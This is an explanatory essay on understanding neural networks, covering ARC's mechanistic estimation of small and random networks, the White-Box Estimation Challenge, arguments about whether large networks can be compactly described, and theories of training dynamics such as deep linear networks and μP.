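ARC's researchers used what they learned from the trained network to build a perfect version by hand, and this version shows the method most clearly. All its weights are 1 or −1. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the hidden units hold 3 and 0 after the first step. At the second step, the first unit receives −3 + 5 = 2 and the second receives 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the first. For any two numbers, the scores are x₁ − x₀ and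 x₀ − x₁.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. Let D be the second position's score minus the first's, which should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is. Because the network uses only ReLU and has no added constants, D is a different simple formula in each of six wedge-shaped regions that meet at the point (0, 0). In every region,

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

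where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the region.

| Regions | Inputs | Coefficients | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Both numbers have the same sign and x₁ is well further from zero | a₀ < a₁ | Always right |
| Two | The signs differ, or x₀ is well further from zero | a₀ > a₁ | Always right |
| Two | The wedges around the line x₀ = x₁ | a₀ and a₁ equal to about 1 part in 2,048 | Right except in a thin sliver |

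For example, the input 1, 4 might fall in one of the regions where a₀ < a₁. D is then a₀ − 4a₁, which must be negative, so the network correctly picks the first position.

All the errors come from the slivers. The network changes its answer where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, which is a line with a slope of about 1 ± 1/2,048, but it ought to change along the line x₀ = x₁, whose slope is exactly 1. The angle between the two lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian, and there is one sliver on each side of the point (0, 0). The random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from that point, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is

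2 × (1/4,096) / 2π = 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the rate that ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas estimating such a rare error from random inputs would take tens of thousands of runs. ARC calls a number deduced in this way a mechanistic estimate, and counts the surprise in the explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1. ARC first rescales the hidden units so that the weights in u are 1 and −1, which costs nothing because it leaves the network's outputs unchanged.
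- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions.
- 22 bits for the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the two middle regions. Two numbers would agree this closely by chance about once in 2¹¹ tries, so each region costs 11 bits.

The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. The surprise given the explanation is close to 0, because the calculation predicts the error rate almost exactly. ARC considers it plausible that training applied about 40 bits of optimisation, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle regions nearly equal. ARC is "relatively comfortable" calling this a full understanding.

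The analysis derives the regions from the weights and the accuracy from the regions, without interpreting either hidden unit. The units are easy to label afterwards in a network this small, since in the hand-built version they hold the positive parts of x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. But the formal description didn't require these labels, which is evidence against the idea that the second level must come before the fourth.

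### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical. The surprise of the explanation would grow with the number of regions and eventually exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is the most optimisation that could have gone into selecting those weights.

The next network in ARC's case study has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC's researchers shortened the analysis by using approximate symmetries, where some parts of the network behave almost like copies of others. They made two estimates of the accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and both were roughly as efficient as random sampling. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand this network but are less sure than they are about the smaller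 one. They also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

The third network has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, and it finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. As of January 2026, ARC had not fully understood it despite a lot of work, but its researchers had identified what five of the units do. Two of them together track the largest number so far. The other three compare the latest number with the largest so far, though two of these leave out one earlier number. Leaving out a number is useful because it changes the maximum only when that number is the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest.

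ARC's researchers extended this idea to build a network with 22 hidden units that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn and is right 99% of the time. This shows that the method works, but not that the trained network uses it throughout. They could not match most of the trained network's units to units in their own version. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that are hard to simplify, and the researchers had not dealt with the errors in their approximations. They knew several components and how they interact but could not use this to estimate the accuracy well, which shows that people can make real progress at the second and third levels without getting close to the fourth.

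The failure is striking because a computer can estimate the accuracy almost instantly by sampling. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs typically gives an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC's challenge is to design a mechanistic method that estimates the accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Since one estimate could be close by luck, the method must also work on average for altered or retrained versions of the network. ARC said that it would consider success a major breakthrough, and that full understanding by surprise accounting would be even harder.

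### Attempts since January 2026

Several readers took up the challenge. One found a formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the signals into four of the units. It is based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest appeared. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce the formula and had not looked at large parts of the network.

Martin Keane found that the network is right every time if all the inputs except the largest two are set to zero. Keane also found that removing almost any unit does a lot of damage, so a small circuit is unlikely to explain the behaviour. ARC asked whether this work could lead to an estimate of the accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. Keane then showed that once the active units at each step are known, the remaining calculation is linear and can be done with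 ordinary algebra, but was not sure that this met the terms of the challenge. Neither reader reported an estimate that competes with sampling.

ARC has since had more success with networks whose weights are random. In a personal account of ARC's work, one of its researchers describes a method that estimates the average output of such networks more efficiently than sampling. Random weights fit the assumption that parts have no special relationship, but training creates relationships that someone has to find. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks as a key challenge and suggests that explaining them will probably require access to the training process. Even with random weights, it is still unclear whether the approach can match sampling on very deep or narrow networks.

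The gap is far wider for the models that people use. *Returning to ARC*, an announcement by ARC's executive director, gives the example of the language model GPT-5.6 solving randomly generated mathematics problems. Anyone can measure how often it succeeds, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. The director thinks an explanation very likely exists, but sees less than a 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the model.

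### How much of the count is a matter of judgement

The figure of 40 bits is less exact than it looks, because it counts four comparisons twice. In each of the four outer regions, only one hidden unit is active at the end, so which coefficient is larger depends only on whether one of the weights in W is greater than 1. The first 14 bits already cover those four comparisons. Removing the duplicates would reduce the total to 36, but the definition of surprise accounting does not rule out this mistake.

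The count also depends on what people would have expected without an explanation. In the logic circuit, noticing the final OR gate adds 1 bit because ARC assumes that AND and OR gates are equally common. If three-quarters of gates in such circuits were OR gates, it would add only about 0.4 bits. ARC acknowledged that its choice of assumption is arbitrary and that it had not found a way to settle it.

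The other side of the comparison, the number of bits of optimisation that training applied to the ten-parameter network, is even less certain because ARC did not measure it. The size of the weights sets an upper limit, but if each weight takes 32 bits, that limit is 320 bits, which is too high to show whether an explanation of 40 bits is the best available. Comparing explanations of the same model is safer than claiming full understanding, which depends on two totals that are both partly guesses. Small changes in the assumptions would not reverse the order of the explanations totalling 256, 107 and 23 bits.

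The word "mechanistic" has a similar weakness. It is meant to exclude estimates that assume untested inputs will resemble tested ones, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that it has no formal definition. ARC's researchers rely on shared opinions about which methods qualify. This can work within one group, but outsiders could be unsure whether they have met the challenge, as Keane was. In the personal account, the ARC researcher also admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding the structure behind a surprising behaviour and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher hopes for good examples in simple systems and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

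## Whether a description too large for a person counts as understanding

ARC's researchers could account for nearly everything about a network with ten parameters, but not for one with 432. One possible reason is that larger networks have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that this may be true of any network that does a complicated task well. ARC also doubts that people will ever fully grasp such networks, and hopes to write explanations that an algorithm can use instead.

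### The incompressibility argument

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn to follow that code in a course. The trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People understand a system in a meaningful way only if they have a short description of it.
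2. Doing a complicated task well takes a great deal of information about the world, and most of that information can't be shortened.
3. A network that does such a task well must contain this information, so no short description of the trained network would perform as well as the network does.
4. The training code is short. People can therefore understand how the network came about, but perhaps not how it works.

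Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found such a short list for Go. Players have long tried to write one in instructional books, but any few rules they choose leave out others that matter a lot. Knowledge of everyday objects is also hard to reduce to a few rules. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. Neither fact follows from the other, so a description of what people know about balloons has to list both. A full description would need a similar list for each of the roughly 30,000 kinds of object that people recognise.

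The first premise is open to doubt, because people understand some things whose full descriptions are too long to hold in mind at once. Engineers understand the MOS 6502 chip by treating it as a few kinds of unit made of smaller units. Lillicrap and Kording could reply that this hierarchy is a short description, since one account of an adder covers every adder on the chip. But in that case, people mainly need a description that divides into parts they can follow separately. It is an open question whether trained networks divide in that way.

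The claim that information can't be shortened is true of facts without any pattern. If a network has memorised the results of a million coin tosses, a description that reproduces them all will almost always need about a million bits, because there are far too few shorter descriptions to cover every possible sequence. Real tasks lie somewhere between coin tosses and tic-tac-toe. Lillicrap and Kording cite as evidence that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. That result reflects the methods of 2019 and doesn't rule out further compression.

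Even if a network's facts can't be shortened, its way of using them might be simple. An encyclopaedia is long, but one sentence explains how to look something up in it. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is a partial example, because the same steps work for many different names. A person could learn the steps and leave the facts in a table. This only helps if the network keeps its facts separate from the steps that use them, which training does not require.

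Go also raises a problem for the third premise. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so it had no training set. An ARC researcher points out that a short program and a random seed, the number that determines every random choice, are in principle enough to specify the network exactly. But using this short description to explain a move would first require repeating the training. To allow for this example, the premise has to be that no description is both short and quick to use, which is harder to establish.

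The last premise is true, but training code provides only limited understanding. Someone who knows the code can change it and train a network for a new purpose, whereas someone who has only the weights can do little except run the network on its original task. However, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks with the same code, and the networks still often disagreed. Nobody could tell from the code which network would give which answer.

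Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may find a language for describing trained networks compactly. They suggest testing such a language by whether programmers can use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. ARC's hand-built versions of its small networks meet this standard, but for tasks far simpler than recognising a cat. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that a rough description could predict some behaviour well enough to be useful. Their argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the possibility of complete understanding than to that of the partial understanding most interpretability researchers seek.

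### How hard it is to find and check a circuit

A network could have a short description that nobody is able to find. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, offers some evidence about this. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, 2024) shows that many versions of the problem of finding circuits are intractable, even in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks. No algorithm can solve every case of these versions in time that grows no faster than polynomially with the size of the network, assuming that P ≠ NP, which is standard in the field but unproved. Many versions stay hard even if approximate answers are acceptable.

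The number of possible circuits doubles with each extra unit, so a network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ of them. Checking a circuit can also take a very long time. Wang and colleagues' completeness test covers every subset of a circuit's parts, and the 26 heads in their indirect-object circuit have 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets.

These hardness results concern the worst case. To prove one, researchers typically show how to build a network that encodes a known hard problem, so that any method that worked on every network would also solve that problem. Training may never produce such a network. The results imply that no fast method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network, so a fast method must either rely on special properties of trained networks or sometimes fail. They don't establish how often it would fail on real models, or how long a search would take on a network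 of a particular size.

Adolfi and colleagues also identified easier questions. For example, a researcher can switch off units one at a time until the network's output on a particular input changes, then restore the last unit. The remaining circuit gives the original output and contains at least one unit it needs, although others may be unnecessary.

The ARC researcher notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that an observer with realistic computing power can learn only how its outputs depend on its inputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to follow the training process and record new structure as it forms. In one version of its proposal, finding the explanation may take about as much computation as training the network.

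### Explanations for an algorithm to use

ARC imagines an explanation written in a formal language. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but an algorithm would use it to estimate facts about the network's behaviour. ARC describes most other interpretability research as aiming for a partial, human understanding, and its own as aiming for a full, algorithmic one.

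Its motivating example involves a detector that classifies an AI model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one output in a million. If someone can tell from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly 3 million samples, whereas estimating the probability of a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

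The answer depends on the conditions being independent. If a hidden connection between them raised the true probability a million times, to 10⁻¹², three million samples would still almost certainly contain no catastrophe. We could not detect the mistake by sampling, so the evidence for independence has to come from the model's structure.

ARC turned this idea into a conjecture that it calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose someone wants to know the average output of a network M with weights θ over random inputs x. They could run the network on 1/ε² random inputs and take the average, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to a first version of the principle, every network design has an estimator G that does at least as well for any weights, given a suitable explanation π. The requirements are:

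- Length: π is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ.
- Time: G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Error: (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)].
- Method: G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

For example, if the output is 1 when a network's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the average output is the network's accuracy and the variance is at most 0.25. If ε = 0.01, G can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network and must estimate the accuracy to within half a percentage point.

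This version has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. If the accuracy is 95.3%, π could include that number and G could copy it, without either of them describing how the network works. ARC closes the loophole by dividing the input into a context c and a remainder x. G must estimate the average output for a randomly chosen context, and the error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

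Suppose 30 of the 40 facts that the bank's network uses are answers to yes-or-no questions, and c specifies those 30 answers. There are then about a billion possible contexts, and G must estimate for each one how often the network approves applicants who fit it. An explanation a few times as long as the weights of a small network is too short to list a billion estimates, so it has to contain something from which G can work them out.

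ARC believes the principle because it thinks a network's average can differ from a simple guess only because of structure or chance. For instance, a logic circuit with 100 inputs might output 1 for 49% of input combinations, when a simple guess would be 50%. Perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The explanation would be that the other 90 inputs make no difference, and G could then check the 1,024 combinations to get the exact answer. Sampling would take about 10,000 runs just to detect the difference. This makes the principle plausible in simple cases, but ARC has not proved it in general.

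### Why "mechanistic" is still informal

Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0 but gives no other information about the network's structure. G runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no structural reason to expect a 1 on the other inputs. That answer seems perverse, but ARC thinks that a network that always outputs 1 must do so for a reason, which a good explanation would include.

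A mechanistic method can use randomness, but avoiding randomness isn't enough to make a method mechanistic. The ARC researcher says that an estimator can choose at random which parts of a network to examine, as long as it doesn't rely on the rest resembling them. This rule applies to the whole network, its components, and anything computed from them. For example, if two neurons' activations are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic method can't infer that they are correlated in general.

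In 2026, ARC tried to find a formal condition to replace the word "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) discusses a conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of the errors over all N is a multiple of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this sum finite. If so, researchers could have told AI systems to search for estimators with a finite sum, without judging whether each one was mechanistic.

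After about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to an abstract version of the conjecture, and ARC verified it with the proof checker Lean. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the main version is very likely false too. The condition would have been an imperfect substitute even if the conjecture were true, because methods that spread their sampled inputs evenly often meet it even though they are not mechanistic. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to match sampling, but people still have to rely on judgement to decide whether an estimator satisfies the principle.

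### Estimates for networks with random weights

ARC has made the most progress on MLPs with random weights. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published in May 2026, starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of each layer's activations in turn, without ever running the network on an input.

It describes these distributions with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the units' average activations, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of units vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, or bell curve, for which they are all zero. The calculation has four steps:

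1. Start with inputs that are independent and Gaussian, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Apply the weights, which change the cumulants by an exact rule. For example, z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has an average of 0 and a variance of 3² + 4² = 25.
3. Apply ReLU, using polynomials that approximate it to get the new cumulants from the old ones. If z is Gaussian with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, the average of ReLU(z) is σ/√(2π), which is about 2.0 when σ = 5.
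4. Repeat the second and third steps for every layer, then read off the average output.

The estimate becomes inexact after the first layer because activations are no longer Gaussian after ReLU. Suppose a second unit receives z′ = 4x₁ − 3x₂, which is independent of z and has the same variance, and the next layer calculates ReLU(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′)). The difference inside the outer ReLU has mean 0 and variance about 17. Treating it as Gaussian gives an average output of 1.65, but the correct value is 1.41. One reason is that both units have an activation of 0 a quarter of the time, so the difference is exactly 0 far more often than a Gaussian variable would be.

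Each unit in a wide network adds up hundreds of activations, which brings the total much closer to a bell curve. Tracking higher-order cumulants corrects some of the remaining error. With n units per layer and cumulants tracked up to order K, the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/nᴷ.

For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², because each run multiplies the activations by matrices with n² weights. ARC's best version takes time proportional to n/ε², which is a factor of n faster. The proof covers networks of fixed depth as n grows, with polynomials in place of ReLU, and requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n².

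A proof about growing widths guarantees nothing for any particular width, so the researchers also tested ReLU networks with 256 units in each layer. They compared each estimate with an average over about 17 billion samples. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. The researchers conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then multiply that limit by 16 when K = 4.

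The method did especially well on rare events. In one test with 256 units per layer, it estimated how often an activation would exceed a threshold. Its estimates were within 30% for events as rare as 1 in 570,000, and it used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would almost always miss an event that rare.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers have not optimised the software. The larger limitation is that the weights are random. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Each training step would be an inductive step, which ARC has yet to work out. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a layer of 256 units has about 183 million distinct fourth-order cumulants. ARC suspects that an explanation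 could record which ones to track and update the record after each training step. An algorithm might be able to use such a record to predict the network's behaviour, even if the record meant almost nothing to a person.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest in May 2026 to improve on these methods. Participants received the weights of random MLPs and had to estimate the average activation of every unit in the last layer. They could use any method within a limited arithmetic budget. The score was the squared error multiplied by the proportion of the budget used, with that proportion counted as at least one half, so lower scores were better. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the organisers strongly expect the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

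In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed to submissions on 17 October, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make methods based on cumulants more competitive. This cut the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64.

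Many of the first-phase entries did more than draw random inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of evenly spread inputs and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Other participants saved arithmetic by using the weights to identify units they could skip. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey by a participant, describes Team Puffi's entry, which used evenly spread inputs and then corrected the result with a cumulant-based estimate of the first nine layers. The correction reduced the squared error by 17.6%.

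Team Puffi also entered a mostly mechanistic method. On a set of 30 networks, its squared error was 77% lower than that of ARC's method with third-order cumulants, but nearly eight times that of evenly spread inputs. Another participant calculated that a method given the true averages and covariances at every layer would have scored about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ for Team Puffi's corrected sampling entry. This suggests that averages and covariances contain enough information to do well, and that the difficulty is keeping them accurate through 32 layers.

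The published methods may not be typical. An earlier edition of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a participant who found 864 entries that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. Some second-phase participants combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an early entry that gave 75% of the weight to a method that tracks covariances and 25% to sampling.

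These first-phase results count against ARC's expectation about the best algorithms, at least for deep networks and the methods people have found so far. They count less against the matching sampling principle, which is only that a suitable estimator exists and so is hard to refute by failing to find one. The contest scored accuracy rather than insight, so ARC offered separate prizes for ideas. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the judges were less interested in methods that relied heavily on sampling or on indecipherable code.

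### Prediction without human grasp

Suppose ARC eventually succeeds with trained networks, and an estimator correctly predicts how often a language model will cause a catastrophe. Philosophers could still disagree about whether anyone understands the model. On de Regt's account, nobody would understand it, because understanding requires a theory that is intelligible to the scientists who use it. Kelp's account also requires someone to know how the facts about the model fit together, but those connections would be recorded only in a file that nobody can read.

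A person who receives only the estimate would also find it hard to tell when it was wrong. ARC relies on the method being accurate on average over many possible training runs, and does not require the estimator to verify the explanation it receives. People could check the estimator's estimates of common events against samples, but not its estimate of an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Thomas Tymoczko's *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) raised a similar concern about the four-color theorem, whose proof required a computer to check more cases than a person could. It argued that accepting such a proof was partly like accepting the result of an experiment.

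People who define understanding as an ability, however, have less reason to require that a person be able to grasp the description. An estimator that could answer what-if questions about a billion contexts would do far better than any person by Ylikoski's measure. Requiring an explanation to fit in a human mind also makes understanding depend on the limits of human memory, which have nothing to do with how the network works. Lillicrap and Kording themselves suggest that more capable AI systems might understand networks that people never can.

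Anyone who holds this view has to explain why the network doesn't already understand itself. Running it predicts all its outputs perfectly, and running it with a part switched off predicts the effect of removing that part. If this doesn't count as understanding, then understanding depends on how a method reaches its answers as well as on whether they are correct. ARC excludes simply running the network by requiring estimates to be "mechanistic", but it can't yet define that term, and its idea of algorithmic understanding depends on it.

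People who think understanding requires a human to grasp the description have to say how much of it the human must grasp. The researchers who designed ARC's method for random networks understand why it works, along with a general fact about wide networks. They could explain how the method handles any one layer, but a computer works out the details for a particular network, and no person could follow all the numbers. The five levels allow for this because they apply to methods as well as people, so an estimator could reach the fourth level for a model whose users are still at the first.

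## The fifth level: theories of why training produces such models

ARC's description of its ten-parameter network accounts for the error rate of about 1 in 13,000. A formal description like this covers one set of weights, regardless of how training produced them. It doesn't explain why training made two pairs of coefficients so nearly equal, or predict how often the network would be wrong if it had trained for half as long. Answering those questions requires an explanatory theory, which covers many models at once and predicts how the result would differ if the data, the training or the architecture (the layout of layers and connections) changed.

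Suppose the bank wants to know whether a new network would still rely on postcode if it were trained on records in which income and postcode were unrelated. At present, the usual way to find out is to run the training code on those records. A perfect description of the existing network would not answer the question, and neither would reading the training code, which Lillicrap and Kording consider easy enough to understand.

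### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of this kind is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, because training moves a model step by step through the space of possible weights, much as forces move an object through physical space. They cite five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
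- Networks become easier to analyse as their width (the number of units in a layer) approaches infinity, just as gases do when the number of molecules is very large. Depending on how the weights are scaled, the features of an infinitely wide network either stay fixed during training or adapt to the data.
- Some aggregate quantities obey simple laws. For example, a model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, falls predictably as the amount of data grows.
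- Theorists can separate out the effects of hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose before training.
- Different systems often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

One of the laws concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. If a model has a single weight w and its loss is ½cw², the curvature is c. Each training step subtracts the learning rate η times the slope cw, so w becomes (1 − ηc)w. If η = 0.01 and c = 250, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and w swings further from the minimum each time. The steps are stable only if c is below 2/η, which here is 200. When researchers train real networks on all the data at every step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. It stops rising because the swings push the weights towards flatter regions,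 but according to Simon and colleagues, theorists can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues are optimistic mainly because researchers know the update rule exactly and can record every weight at every step of training, so the obstacle is complexity rather than missing information. They expect averages to be much simpler than individual weights, and they don't aim to describe everything. They want a theory that starts from the training rule, makes numerical predictions that simple experiments can check, and includes the conditions under which it fails.

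### Why some networks learn in stages

The best-known exact solution is in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies deep linear networks. These networks have no nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between their layers. With two layers of weights, the network computes y = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training adjusts W₁ and W₂ separately, and the change in each depends on the other, so learning proceeds quite differently than it would with one matrix.

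*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates the solution with a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly extended version of this example, all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this information into independent patterns, each with a strength s. The pattern common to all four items has a strength of √7 (about 2.65), the difference between animals and plants has a strength of √3 (about 1.73), and the differences between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1.

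Let u be how strongly the network has learned a pattern, starting from a small value u₀. Then

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. The solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

Learning is slow at first because each layer changes in proportion to the weights in the other layer, which are nearly zero. It then speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. In a network with one layer of weights, the equation is τ du/dt = s − u, and there is no slow start. With u₀ = 0.001, the two equations give these times:

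| Pattern | Strength | Half learned, two layers | Half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.5τ | 0.7τ |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.2τ | 0.7τ |
| Canary versus salmon, oak versus rose | 1 | 3.5τ | 0.7τ |

When the two-layer network has half learned the difference between animals and plants, it has learned 97% of what all four items share but only 7% of the difference between the canary and the salmon.

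This is an explanatory theory of a small class of networks because it predicts the results of different training. Removing a layer makes the stages disappear. Deleting "moves" and "has roots" from the data lowers the strength of the animal–plant pattern to 1, and the network then learns it no sooner than the finer distinctions. The choice of loss also matters. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a related network that learned all its patterns at once when the loss gave some errors more weight than others.

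In 2013, Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulated networks that learned 32 items with 1,000 properties each, arranged like a family tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights, and for networks with a nonlinear function between the layers. The researchers also predicted that, from suitable starting weights, very deep linear networks would need only limited extra training time compared with shallow ones. They trained networks of 3 to 100 layers to recognise handwritten digits, and the training time levelled off with depth, as predicted.

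The solution is exact only for uncorrelated inputs, squared error and special starting weights. Linear networks also do badly at most real tasks, and Saxe and colleagues warned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. Other researchers have since found that nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions first, which broadly agrees with the theory but doesn't test its numerical predictions.

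The solution gives almost no information about the hidden units. Someone could rotate the hidden activity and adjust W₂ to undo the rotation, and the network would give the same outputs and learn at the same rate. So a person can predict what these networks will learn, and when, without knowing what any unit represents. This is strong evidence that the fifth level doesn't require the second, at least for simple networks.

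### Copying settings from small models to large ones

The learning rate is one of the most important hyperparameters. A rate that is too low wastes computing power, and one that is too high makes training unstable. Trying many values on the largest models takes too much computing power, so developers would like to find the best value on a small model and reuse it. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes a way to do this called maximal update parametrization, or μP.

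In the middle layers of a network, the learning rate should shrink as the width grows, for roughly the following reason. A unit in a layer of width n adds up n weighted inputs. The initial weights are random, so these terms mostly cancel out. But training changes the weights in ways that depend on the inputs, so the changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. With Adam, a common training algorithm, each step changes every weight by about the learning rate η, so the sum changes by about ηn. To keep that change the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/n. A layer 64 times as wide therefore needs a learning rate 64 times smaller. Other layers follow different rules.

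With ordinary settings, the best learning rate for a simple image network shifted by about a factor of ten as its width grew from 256 to 8,192. Under μP, the best base learning rate was the same at widths 128 and 8,192. The researchers then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training. The researchers couldn't check whether the copied settings were the best possible, because a search at that size would have taken too much compute.

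*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) directly measures how much copying raises the loss, using smaller models and a newer rule that adjusts the learning rate for both width and the amount of training data. Using one base rate throughout raised the loss by at most 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits) compared with the best rate for each case. One of the larger models had a loss of about 2.47 nats, so the increase was at most about 0.2%.

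These predictions are good, but the explanation behind them may be wrong. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that μP's key assumption, that weight changes line up with the inputs equally well at every width, held only briefly at the start of training. After that, wide and narrow layers needed changes of the same size relative to their weights, whereas μP prescribes relative changes only a quarter as large for a layer 16 times as wide. Learning rates still transferred well because developers combine μP with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, and the version of weight decay that works best gradually cancels μP's reduction. On this account, μP mostly provides a gentle start to training, and Kosson and colleagues could largely replace it with an explicit one.

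To find the source of μP's advantage, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of four differences between μP and ordinary settings in language models. Almost all of the benefit came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each word. Looking up a word does not involve adding n inputs, so this layer's learning rate does not need to be reduced as the model gets wider. Their result is compatible with the work on weight decay, because the ordinary settings in their comparison already reduced the learning rate in the middle layers.

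*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) reports a proof that the best learning rate for deep linear networks under μP approaches a fixed value as width grows, but notes that the proof doesn't guarantee this happens fast enough to be useful. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether learning rates transfer between networks of different depths.

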